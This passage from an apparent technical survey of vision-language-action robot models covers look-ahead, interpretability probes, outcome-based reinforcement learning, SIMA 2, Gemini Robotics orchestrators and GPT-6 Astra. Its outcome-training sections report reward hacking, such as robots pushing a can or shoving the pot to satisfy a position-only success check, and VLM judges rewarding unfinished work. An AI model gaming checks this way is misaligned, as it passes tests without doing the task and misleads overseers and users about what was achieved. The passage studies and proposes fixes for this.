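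Some developers now build look-ahead into VLAs deliberately. *HiFOR* (2026) distinguishes models that predict the future as hidden states from models that generate future images. *PLaW-VLA* (2026) takes the first approach, predicting hidden future states before it generates a movement. *PHR-VLA* (2026) adds a small part to SmolVLA during training so that the activations behind a planned movement also encode how the scene will change. In *Spatially Grounded Latent Lookahead for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the predicted future feeds back into the action expert at every step of flow matching. These designs show that a VLA can use look-ahead, but they do not show that ordinary imitation training produces it.

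### Selecting a movement or planning one

An ordinary VLA may select a learned behavior and adjust its details, as Chen and colleagues concluded about π0.5. Or it may have begun to plan, representing possible futures and selecting a movement based on where it would lead.

The selector reading better fits VLAs fine-tuned on small sets of tasks. A single direction in the activations can trigger a whole task, and when objects change places, the robot often goes to a location it learned in training. Grant and colleagues also cite a study in which blending the text activations of two tasks made π0 perform one behavior after the other. A selector could produce this sequence without planning if it can switch between learned behaviors partway through.

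However, the unmodified arm followed the displaced object, so the stored behaviors can't be fixed paths and are more like learned ways of responding to a scene. The evidence also comes mostly from LIBERO, whose short and familiar tasks require little planning. Grant and colleagues consider it an open question whether the newer abilities of π0.7 come from combining skills in new ways or from a larger stock of memorized movements.

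A decisive test of planning would be to block the robot's usual route partway through a task. If the network is planning, its representation of the later steps should change before the arm changes course, and editing that representation should send the arm along a different route to the same goal.

### Whether inspection could replace a readable plan

A probe on a VLA can provide something like SayCan's readable plan, but only for a few known questions, such as which of two objects the robot is about to take. It can also warn of failure. In Grant and colleagues' tests, probes on GR00T N1.5 predicted with 96.4% accuracy whether an attempt would succeed. Molinari and colleagues propose translating the predicted change in the scene into named features, so that a person could veto a movement before the robot makes it, but they have not tested this system.

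Written reasoning may have no influence on the robot's movement. Monitoring an internal state avoids this problem if researchers have shown by patching that the state affects the robot's choice.

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, so it can miss something unexpected that a written plan might have revealed. Sparse autoencoders are meant to help because they find features without researchers specifying in advance what to look for, but individual features are hard to rely on. When Grant and colleagues switched off single features, this had no effect on success in 28% to 92% of tests, depending on the model, probably because several features carry the same information.

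An autoencoder can also reproduce the activations well but lose information the robot needs. One version for π0.5 averaged the activations over all the parts of a planned movement. It captured more than 95% of the variation in those averages, but when the robot ran on the reconstructed activations, its success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. With a version that kept the parts separate, the success rate was 81.3%.

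Inspection tools may also stop working when the robot's surroundings change. Grant and colleagues trained an autoencoder on X-VLA's first layer in LIBERO, where it explained 99% of the variation in the activations. It explained 34% when the same model performed simulated tasks for a WidowX arm.

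## Training on results: SIMA 2 and reinforcement learning for robots

The VLAs in these experiments had learned their tasks by copying demonstrators. Many developers now add a stage of outcome training, which rewards each attempt that passes a check at the end. Unlike imitation training, which favors only the demonstrator's movement, outcome training favors any behavior that passes the check, even if no demonstrator did it and the developers wouldn't approve of it.

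### How a reward changes a movement

For a camera image *s* and an instruction *i*, imitation training of a model with action tokens reduces

$$L_{\text{copy}} = -\log p_\theta(a^{\text{demo}} \mid s, i)$$

where $a^{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstrator's action. Outcome training looks for the weights θ that give the highest average reward over the network's own attempts, τ:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta}[R(\tau)]$$

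In the method of Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, the reward *R* is 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else. Training can't calculate how a small change in the weights would have altered the path of a falling cup, so it compares attempts with one another. The network makes eight attempts from the same starting scene, choosing its action tokens partly at random, and each attempt *j* gets an *advantage*:

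$$A_j = \frac{R_j - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Apart from a limit on the size of each update, the loss for every action token in the attempt is then

$$L_{\text{outcome}} = -A_j \log p_\theta(a^{\text{own}} \mid s, i)$$

This is the copying loss, except that the network's own action replaces the demonstrator's, and the advantage determines whether that action becomes more or less likely.

Suppose two of eight attempts to put a can next to a pot succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If the robot carried the can in one successful attempt and knocked it into place with its elbow in the other, both behaviors get the same credit.

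Every token in an attempt also gets the attempt's advantage, including tokens for pointless detours. A detour that doesn't affect the outcome occurs about as often in failures as in successes, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel over many attempts. When all eight attempts in a group have the same outcome, every advantage is zero and the network learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 10%, all eight attempts fail in 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of groups. Li and colleagues discard groups with identical outcomes and collect new ones.

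To encourage new behavior, they also made the choice of tokens more random, let a token's probability rise by up to 28% per update instead of the usual 20%, and removed a common penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Without that penalty, nothing in the objective holds the network to the demonstrators' way of doing a task.

### What trial and error adds to imitation

Li and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT first on demonstrations and then on outcomes in simulation. The table shows average success rates. RoboTwin 2.0 is a set of simulated tasks for two robot arms.

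| Test | After imitation | After outcome training as well |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| 12 RoboTwin tasks, 1,000 demonstrations each | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Five RoboTwin tasks, 100 demonstrations each | 7.3% | 25.4% |
| Five RoboTwin tasks, no demonstrations | 0% | 0% |
| Four tasks on real arms, trained only in simulation | 17.5% | 38.5% |

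With one demonstration per task followed by practice, the model outperformed one trained by imitation alone on 50 demonstrations per task. Outcome training strengthens behavior that the network already produces occasionally, so a network that never succeeds has no successes to learn from, which explains the row of zeros.

Outcome training also did less damage to other skills than further imitation training. Li and colleagues trained the model on nine of the ten tasks in a LIBERO set and tested it on the tenth. Further imitation training usually lowered success on the tenth task, often to 0%, while outcome training raised it in every case they tested, once by 36.5 points. Outcome training presumably overwrites less of what the network has already learned because it works on the network's own behavior.

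A robot's success rate can rise without the robot following its instructions more closely. If each scene has only one task, a network can earn every reward while ignoring the instruction, just as it could match every demonstration that way. Training on results therefore needs varied instructions in the same scene as much as imitation training does.

Training with rewards also tends to make robots faster. *VLA-RL* (2025) reports that attempts became steadily shorter as outcome training progressed. Language models trained with rewards, by contrast, often produce longer reasoning.

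### Practice on real robots

Models with an action expert need a different method, because flow matching doesn't readily give the probability of a movement. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one adaptation, which trains the expert on the movements it generates, but only at the few noise levels used to generate them, whereas imitation training covers the whole range from pure noise to finished movement.

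Physical Intelligence found a way to keep the copying loss and still learn from results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, trained two-armed robots to fold laundry, assemble cardboard boxes and make espresso. A person labels each attempt as a success or a failure, and the reward at step *t* of an attempt that ends at step *T* is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

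The constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ is large. Each step subtracts one point, so a fast success scores higher than a slow one. A separate value function, built on a smaller VLM, takes the instruction and images of the scene as input. When an attempt is going well, its estimate is minus the number of steps left.

The training then goes as follows:

1. The robot attempts the task, and a person sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
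2. The value function learns from all the attempts so far.
3. A program calculates the advantage of each recorded action, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in the value estimate.
4. The program adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input if the advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" if it doesn't. Human corrections always count as positive.
5. The VLA learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, given their labels.
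6. When the robot works, its input always contains the positive label.

Suppose the value function predicts 60 more steps to fold a shirt. Ten steps later, it predicts 45. The advantage is −10 + (−45) − (−60) = 5, so those ten steps did the work of fifteen. If the later prediction is 55 instead, the advantage is −5. With *I* for the label and α for a weight, the loss is

$$L = -\log p_\theta(a \mid s, i) - \alpha \log p_\theta(a \mid I, s, i)$$

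Both terms reward the network for reproducing recorded actions, and the results affect training only through the label. The network learns what successful, efficient work looks like, and a word in its input prompts it to work that way. A developer could in principle change that word, but couldn't do the same with a preference that exists only in the weights.

After practicing on the robots, the model made more than twice as many successful espressos per hour and, in a laundry test with many kinds of clothing, successfully folded more than twice as many items per hour. Its failure rate on both tasks fell by roughly half. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except the varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. Amin and colleagues also trained models on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods, and on a simpler laundry task both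 folded far fewer items per hour than the final model.

Another test showed that training on results can correct a specific mistake. Amin and colleagues laid a T-shirt flat in a position from which the earlier model often folded it incorrectly, and counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centered and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without new demonstrations or corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

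People still had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. The robot found new solutions only through random variation in its movements and human corrections. It is therefore less likely than a simulated robot to come up with an unexpected strategy, and a person watching is more likely to notice if it does.

### Passing the check without doing the task

In the RoboTwin task of moving a can next to a pot, every demonstrator grasped the can, carried it over and put it down. After outcome training, Li and colleagues' model pushed the can into place instead. It also pushed the object in a task of placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and compare it to the "aha moment" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning.

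The reward was 1 whenever the can ended up next to the pot, even if the robot had pushed it there. Pushing is a good solution if only the can's final position matters, but a bad one if the can is open and full or if the user wanted the robot to lift it.

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prism-GRPO*, found a clearer case of exploitation in the same task. They say the instruction requires the robot to lift the can and place it beside the pot, but the success check covers only the objects' final positions. Some of their trained robots left the can alone and shoved the pot toward it. They counted a success as a "shove-cheat" if the pot had moved at least 10 centimeters.

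They compared three training methods, with five training runs each. The first row of the table shows Li and colleagues' approach. RL-ZVP also learns from groups of attempts that all had the same outcome, by using the network's uncertainty about its own actions. Prism-GRPO adds a score for clean work.

| Method | Shove-cheats in simulation, lowest and highest run | Clean successes on a real arm | Shove-cheats on a real arm |
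|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for success only | 0.7% and 7.0% | 4 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| RL-ZVP | 0.6% and 20.0% | 2 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Prism-GRPO | 0.6% and 1.3% | 6 of 25 | 0 of 25 |

The real-arm trials are too few to rank the methods by clean successes, but they show that a shortcut learned in simulation can transfer to real hardware.

The shortcut began as an accident. When the can stood to the left of the pot, the robot was supposed to use its left arm, but it sometimes repeated the pickup movement it had learned for the right arm and hit the pot on the way. The simulator exaggerated how far the blow moved the pot, so the pot occasionally landed next to the can, and the checker counted this as a success. Training rewarded these successes, which made the robot more likely to hit the pot again. On the real arm, the same blow moved the pot much less, so the shortcut often failed.

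Prism-GRPO discourages this by adding a quality score *q*, between 0 and 1, to the reward for success:

$$R = \text{success} + 0.2\,q$$

The score is higher when the robot avoids hitting other objects hard. A careful placement with a *q* of 0.9 scores 1.18, a violent shove with a *q* of 0.1 scores 1.02, and a failure scores at most 0.2. With the extra term, attempts with the same outcome can also be ranked, so the robot needed 22% to 56% fewer attempts to match the best success rate reached by training on success alone. However, this fix works because the shove involves a hard collision, and a gentle shortcut would still get the full score.

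Replacing the geometric check with a VLM that watches the robot gives the policy other ways to earn reward without completing the task. In an assembly task in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a VLM judge often reported success before the work was complete. Its rewards rose during training, but the policy never learned to complete the task. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied VLMs with 2 to 32 billion weights, none of which controlled robots. Rewarding the models for using certain keywords as evidence could introduce new shortcuts, and tying the reward to meaning helped reduce them.

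A flawed check can make a robot choose the wrong movement even if the weights never change. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had π0.5 propose several movements and used a program to select the one with the best predicted result. They deliberately added errors to the program's predictions and tested it on 60 simulated cases. As the number of candidates grew, the program more often selected movements whose high scores came from those errors. Wu and colleagues' run-time check, which compares up to ten candidate movements with the robot's written plan, could fail in the same way if its simulator or VLM judge were less accurate.

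Rewards for results can shape written reasoning too. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Thinker*, trained a VLA that reasons in text and can zoom in on part of the image before it acts. Its reward is

$$R = \alpha_s I_{\text{success}} + \alpha_f I_{\text{format}}$$

where the second term checks only that the reasoning has the right format. The model gets no reward for correct reasoning as such. It reached 97.5% on LIBERO, 6.5 points above the model it started from, though the zoom tool and the training on written reasoning may account for part of that gain. With this reward, false reasoning costs the model nothing as long as the robot succeeds, so the method gives no assurance that a person could rely on the text. The driving models whose steering improved without better reasoning are an example of what can happen.

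### SIMA 2

The most ambitious use of outcome training in a VLA described in detail so far is in video games. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (December 2025) presents an agent that sees the screen and plays with a keyboard and mouse, as a person would. It gets no hidden information from the game. It outputs structured text, which a program converts into key presses, mouse movements, messages to the user or private reasoning.

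The agent starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small and fast version of Google's Gemini model. Its training has two main stages:

1. *Imitation.* The team fine-tuned the model on a mixture of gameplay and Gemini's ordinary pretraining data. Most of the gameplay came from people. In some sessions, one person gave live instructions while another played. In others, players described afterward what they had done. For a smaller set of recordings, the larger Gemini Pro model wrote reasoning and dialogue to match the actions.
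2. *Reinforcement learning.* The agent practiced tasks that each consist of a saved game state, an instruction and a program that verifies the result. It received a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the scene. Some tasks carried extra rewards for following instructions and for being controllable.

Recordings are more reliable for teaching goals when the player received the instruction before playing, because the instruction caused the player's actions. A description written afterward may leave out what the player was trying to do.

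Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of the automatically checked tasks in the training games, and Gemini Pro on 7.0%. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to that of experienced human players under the same time limits. It was still noticeably weaker at combat and gathering resources. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the rewards, because SIMA 2 also has a different base model and more training data than SIMA 1.

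The team also tested the agent in games it had never played. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed at least one task in 26 of 50 task types, while SIMA 1 did so in only two. These figures count types of task, so they don't show how often either agent succeeded. People new to Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on a sample of 16 tasks. In ASKA, a Viking survival game, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points.

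SIMA 2 also shows general competence with language. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house and walked there. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although its gameplay data were in English.

Gemini paid a price for these skills. The table shows how far SIMA 2's scores fell relative to the original model's.

| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
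|---|---|---|
| Code (LiveCodeBench) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Math (AIME) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are relative losses, so a model that originally scored 60 on the science test would now score about 48. *SIMA 2* calls the losses minor, which understates the loss of a fifth of the science score. They are still much smaller than the losses of OpenVLA, whose scores fell to zero on several tests of reading and picture understanding. Mixing pretraining data into the gameplay data probably explains much of the difference. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect, since math scores partly recovered while code and science scores fell further.

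SIMA 2 also learned to stop when a task is done, which many VLAs do badly. Some of the recordings with added reasoning show the agent doing nothing after a task ends. Some tests limit how many actions the agent may take after it finishes, and others require the sign of success to stay on the screen for several seconds. The description of the main reinforcement learning stage includes no specific reward for staying still.

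### Practice with tasks and scores from Gemini

To let SIMA 2 practice in new games without more human demonstrations or hand-written reward programs, the team built a loop out of Gemini models:

1. A *task setter* looks at the current situation and writes an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
3. A *reward model* watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100. Its scoring guide covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
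4. SIMA 2 trains on its own scored attempts, and the loop starts again. The task setter can use earlier results to concentrate on weak skills.

The team adjusted the scoring guide until the scores matched people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small sample.

In the game ASKA, the SIMA 2 researchers first replaced the task setter with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially passed the threshold on fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it passed on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours.

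These scores came from the same kind of Gemini reward model used to train the agent. Some of the improvement could therefore be behavior that earns high scores without completing the task, as in the assembly task, where rewards rose but the policy never succeeded. The agent did visibly learn new things, such as how to find a rain collector, so some of the gain is real. But the claim that it overtook experienced players needs independent evaluation.

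The full loop, including the task setter, produced better evidence, because lenient scoring by a video judge can't explain the result. The team prompted the task setter to focus on skills that matter for progress in ASKA, then gave the trained agent instructions by hand. The agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a Google model that generates lifelike scenes a user can move through, and Gemini again scored the attempts. SIMA 2 practiced in city scenes, where its scores often rose by 25 points or more. It also did better on most of the tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practiced.

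*SIMA 2* reports that its agent still has trouble with precise control, complicated scenes, and very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checks on whether the goal has been met. The agent's memory is also short, because a longer history would slow its reactions. For harder requests, the team had the larger Gemini Pro model plan for the agent.

### Goals after outcome training

Outcome training gives the weights more influence over how a VLA reaches a goal. A VLA that copies demonstrations grasps a can because a demonstrator did, whereas one trained on outcomes may learn to push it because pushing worked. This makes the robot more like an agent that pursues results, but the search for a method may have taken place entirely during training. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, training is certainly an optimizer, while the finished network may only repeat what training found. To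 show that the network itself chooses methods for their results, researchers would have to make pushing fail partway through an attempt and see whether the network switches to a method that would still work.

The VLA still receives its goal as text. Amin and colleagues' robots receive an instruction, their value function estimates progress toward it, and SIMA 2's checks are specific to the task it was given. In SIMA 2's practice loop, however, another model writes the instruction. People can read the goal, but no one has to read or approve it before the agent starts training on it. They control the goals mainly through the prompt given to the model that sets the tasks.

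None of the papers on outcome-trained VLAs discussed here reports a test for a standing aim, so their high success rates are little evidence of whether one exists. The training does make some standing aims more plausible than others. Amin and colleagues trained specialists, each on a single type of task. An espresso specialist gets nearly the same request every time, so the reward does little to make the network depend on the request. This could produce a very capable trained default. A first test would be to ask the specialist to wipe the counter with the coffee equipment in reach. If it made espresso anyway, the experimenters could move the cup or block the usual route, and repeat the test with the version from before outcome training.

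Training SIMA 2 on varied tasks discourages any aim that interferes with most of them. An agent that always headed for the nearest campfire would lose many rewards. But an aim that helps with many tasks, such as collecting materials, would lose the agent few rewards and might even earn it more. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in a much simpler agent, which kept collecting keys when it already had more than it could use. The practice loop's penalty for unnecessary actions should discourage needless collecting in SIMA 2, at least when the judge detects it. An experimenter could check by giving the agent tasks for which materials are useless, scattering some along the way, and counting how often it stops to pick them up.

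## Why leading systems still use a separate planner

VLAs have not fully taken over planning. Google DeepMind's robots use one model to plan and another, a VLA, to control movement. The SIMA 2 team similarly had a larger model plan for harder requests. The planner sends the VLA ordinary sentences, so the overall goal of a long task is again text outside the network that controls the arm.

### The two models in Gemini Robotics

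The first Gemini Robotics family, from March 2025, included a VLA and Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"), a VLM for reasoning about physical scenes. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* combines their successors into one system. The VLM, called the *orchestrator*, interacts with the user, breaks the request into steps and determines when each step is complete. The VLA is one of its tools, which it calls with a plain-language instruction, much as it might call a web search.

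*Gemini Robotics 1.5* illustrates this with the request "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London":

1. With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a recent weather forecast, and works out which clothes to take.
2. It writes a plan with instructions such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage" and sends them to the VLA.
3. The VLA divides each instruction into pieces that take a few seconds, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.
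4. It carries out each piece directly, or uses its thinking mode to write out simple motions first.
5. The orchestrator checks whether the step has succeeded before it moves on to the next one.

The VLA doesn't need the weather forecast, because the forecast affects the robot's movements only through the words "rain jacket". A person can read those words before the arm moves.

SayCan's planner could choose only from a list of skills, each with an estimate of its chance of success. The new orchestrator can send the VLA any sentence as an instruction, which makes the system much more flexible, but the orchestrator has to judge for itself whether the robot can carry it out.

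Gemini Robotics 2 kept the two-model design in July 2026. Parada says the orchestrator, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and can coordinate several robots. On November 10, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a newer VLA with better dexterity, reliability and safety.

Other systems pass different things from the planner to the controller. Hi Robot (Lucy Xiaoyang Shi and colleagues, 2025) sends written subgoals to a VLA. Helix, which the robot company Figure introduced in 2025, sends a list of internal numbers from a slow VLM to a motor policy that runs 200 times per second (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). *H-VLA* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work inside one jointly trained model. One part predicts where the gripper should be the next time it opens or closes, and another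 generates the movement toward that position.

| System | What the planning part passes on | What a person can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 and 2 | An instruction in plain language | The next step and the object involved |
| Hi Robot | A subgoal in plain language | The next step and the object involved |
| H-VLA | A gripper position and whether the gripper is open | Where the hand is going, but not why |
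| Helix | A list of internal numbers | Very little without interpretability tools |

A separate planner therefore makes a robot's goals readable only if it outputs them in words. Planners with other kinds of output can still improve performance. On a real two-armed robot, H-VLA beat the best competing system by 10 percentage points with objects in familiar positions and by 47 points in unfamiliar ones. But H-VLA also expresses every position relative to the camera, which may account for part of the gain.

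### Speed, memory and long tasks

An arm needs new commands many times per second, whereas a large VLM can take a second or more to write a plan. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, measured how much of the time this delay leaves a robot's arms idle. They adapted π0.5 so that its VLM wrote a series of target positions and its action expert moved the arms from one to the next. On a real robot, writing a plan took 1.09 seconds on average, and the robot then moved for about half a second before it needed another, so its arms were in motion 29% of the time. When the VLM produced each target in a single pass instead of number by number, planning took 0.125 seconds and the arms moved 66% of the time.

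A planner can also reason while the robot is moving, as ER 2 does, according to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026). The two models can run on different computers. Google DeepMind makes a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself, so a lost internet connection can't interrupt it.

The planner can also use more of a task's history than a VLA such as OpenVLA, which receives only the current image. Google DeepMind lists an input limit of 128,000 tokens for ER 2, so the orchestrator can keep the history in its input and send the VLA only the next instruction.

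Long tasks benefit most from a planner that notices failures. Suppose a task has ten steps and the VLA completes each with a probability of 0.9. Without retries, it finishes the task 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. If the planner notices a fraction *d* of the failures and allows one retry for each, the chance of completing a step is

$$p = 0.9 + 0.1 \times d \times 0.9$$

With perfect detection, *p* is 0.99 and the robot finishes the task about 90% of the time. If the planner notices 80% of the failures, *p* is 0.972 and the robot finishes about 75% of the time. (This assumes that failures do no lasting damage and that the planner never mistakes a success for a failure.)

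VoLoAgent, a system by Chen, Hadfield and colleagues at NVIDIA and the University of Michigan, uses such a planner. In one example, the robot had to put every item on a table, except a red block and a can of tuna, into a bowl. The planner wrote four subgoals and called a VLA for each. When its monitor reported a collision with the bowl, the planner switched to a different tool for placing a block. When the VLA went for another object instead of an orange, the planner tried a separate grasping tool, found the subgoal still incomplete and called the VLA again.

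On the team's 126 test tasks, VoLoAgent succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 10% to 12% for three other systems, but it still failed more than half the time. When a VLA ignores its instruction and takes a familiar object, the mistake matters less if another model checks which object it took.

Developers can also replace one model without retraining the other. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 can direct any VLA, and they tested it with a person steering the robot by remote control. Since a person rarely misunderstands a simple instruction, failures in that test are more likely to be caused by the planner. Keeping the planner separate also avoids the damage that motor training can do to a VLM's language ability. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes its orchestrator as fully retaining Gemini's general abilities, including reasoning and tool use.

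### GPT-6 Astra as both planner and controller

The case for a separate planner rests on the assumption that a general-purpose model can't control a robot well by itself. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, weakened that assumption. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, credits Astra with starting a new era in which a general model directs the robot and uses trained policies as tools. The paper reports that within weeks, systems built around such models had matched or beaten task-specific policies on many benchmarks.

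Zhang and colleagues carried out one of the main evaluations behind this claim. They used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for a robot with two arms, and let Astra choose every target position itself, without a VLA and without any robot training for the experiment. Each turn went as follows:

1. Astra received three camera images, the positions of both arms and a text record of its earlier moves.
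2. It named a target for one or both grippers in meters and degrees, along with a note giving its reason. Alternatively, it could give up.
3. An ordinary program rejected impossible targets, planned a path to valid ones and moved the arms.
4. The next turn began with new images and a measurement of how far each gripper had ended up from its target.

Each attempt allowed at most 100 of these turns and a limited amount of movement. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts, more than any of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard. The table compares its success rates with those of π0.5 and DM0.5, the best of these policies.

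| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 5.5% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 14.7% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 4.6% |
| Open-ended requests | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 6.9% |

Astra leads overall only because of the open-ended requests, the tasks where wording matters most. Without them, DM0.5 would be ahead, at 23.7% to 20.4%. Astra stacked blocks according to a written instruction 40% of the time, compared with 2.7% for the best trained policy. But it never managed to insert tubes into a rack, which DM0.5 did 59.3% of the time. Astra often understood what to do but lacked the skill to do it. In a task based on mahjong, for example, it could identify the correct tile but failed all 50 attempts.

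The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained policies, because Astra also received a description of each task and its scoring stages. The result also does not apply to language models in general. With the same controls, GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time and DeepSeek-Flash 1.9%, though DeepSeek-Flash made only ten attempts per task.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* also warns that RoboDojo studies of Astra differ in the task information they provide and the number of actions they allow. In Harness VLA, a separate system, a memory of earlier attempts substantially improved performance with the same planner and VLA. A benchmark score therefore reflects the whole system, including the software around the model.

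This software can make a large difference. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) describes an agent built around Astra that stacked blocks according to written instructions in 100% of attempts, up from 40% with Zhang and colleagues' controls. It picked the right object from a moving conveyor in 34% of attempts, up from 4%.

Astra also corrected its own mistakes, which suggests it was doing more than repeating learned behavior. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it could pick up the requested object and reversed the directions of its coordinate system without telling it. It still succeeded in four. In one of these, it wrote a note that it had confused forward and backward, then adjusted its moves. The test was tiny, and the permitted range of coordinates also changed, which may have given Astra a hint. Even so, many VLAs in the tests with moved objects kept reaching for the old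 position.

Astra repeatedly made unsafe movements on real robots and damaged equipment. Nobody was hurt, but Zhang and colleagues stopped the tests. Such failures are a good reason to keep a trained motor policy even when the planner can move the arm itself.

*Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested such a combination on ten RoboDojo tasks, using a version of π0.5 fine-tuned for the benchmark. π0.5 supplied 85.6% of the control steps, and Astra generated or corrected the rest. Astra could change the target, prepare the gripper for contact or continue when a task was incomplete. Its influence was probably greater than its share of the steps suggests, since a single correction can determine which object the robot picks up.

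When Astra controls the robot alone, one network again handles both planning and movement, but for a different reason than in a VLA. Astra was not fine-tuned on demonstrations for these tasks, so there is less risk that such training ties a goal to a familiar scene. Each target also comes with a written reason, but in the format Zhang and colleagues used, the reason follows the target, so it may explain a choice Astra has already made.

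### Chances to refuse or stop

When a planner and a VLA communicate in words, a program can check each instruction before the robot moves. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) lists several systems that check proposed actions. Safety Chip compares each action with rules about what may happen and when, blocks violations and prompts the planner again. RoboSafe also uses the robot's recent history, and can block an action or request a new plan.

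An orchestrator can also refuse a request by answering in text and leaving the VLA idle. Google DeepMind reports that ER 2 complies with Gemini's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, the model it builds on. The planner has apparently kept the base model's ability to avoid writing harmful content, although judging physical danger is a different skill.

Google DeepMind introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for that skill, alongside Gemini Robotics 2. It tests whether an orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, recognizes when a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain. The announcements by Parada and by Hansen and Xu describe the benchmark but give no scores.

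Earlier tests suggest that these judgments are difficult. *ARC: Autonomous Robotics Compliance* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, cites results from the older ASIMOV-2.0 benchmark, which tests whether models respect a particular robot's physical limits. Every major model tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, violated those limits at least 30% of the time. The *Embodied AI Abstention Benchmark* contains 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained on only 39.0% of them. ER 2 is newer than these models, and Hansen and Xu report that it follows safety instructions better than its predecessor. Even a perfect score on ASIMOV-Agentic wouldn't establish what a robot is allowed to do in a particular building, which is why *ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient.

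ER 2 can also interrupt a task. In Google DeepMind's tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear. But the company's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, which predates ER 2, cautions that this kind of stopping is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". ER 2's own terms rule out safety-critical uses, such as those in healthcare and transportation.

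To stop at the right time, an orchestrator has to track the task's progress. Hansen and Xu divided tasks into five stages and tested whether ER 2 could identify the stage from individual video frames. It was right 57.4% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among equally common stages. It did better at finding the moment of an important event, with an accuracy of 91.3% and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for deciding when to start the next step, but an error of that size can make a robot spill a lot of coffee while pouring.

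*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* recommends checking four things after every tool call: whether the tool accepted the request, whether it has finished, whether the intended physical change happened, and whether the user's goal has been met. A grasping program may report success while the cup is still on the shelf, so the planner should check a new image. If the user changes the request halfway through a movement, the system needs to confirm that the arm has stopped before it sends a conflicting command. The paper also proposes a fast monitor that can stop the robot without waiting for the planner.

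### When the movement doesn't follow the plan

Even if the planner writes the right instruction, the VLA may do something else. *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers usually train the two models separately and do nothing further to make the words match the movements. Success rates for whole tasks don't show whether each movement matched its instruction.

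Xie and colleagues measured how much their action expert depended on its plan. They erased each target position by replacing it with the arm's current position, then compared success rates (SR) from the same starting scenes:

$$U = \text{SR}(\text{original plan}) - \text{SR}(\text{plan with erased targets})$$

If the expert relies on the targets, *U* should be well above zero. But *U* was 0.0 on LIBERO's long tasks, where the robot succeeded 91.0% of the time with the original plan. The robot completed the task even when the plan was for the arm to stay where it was.

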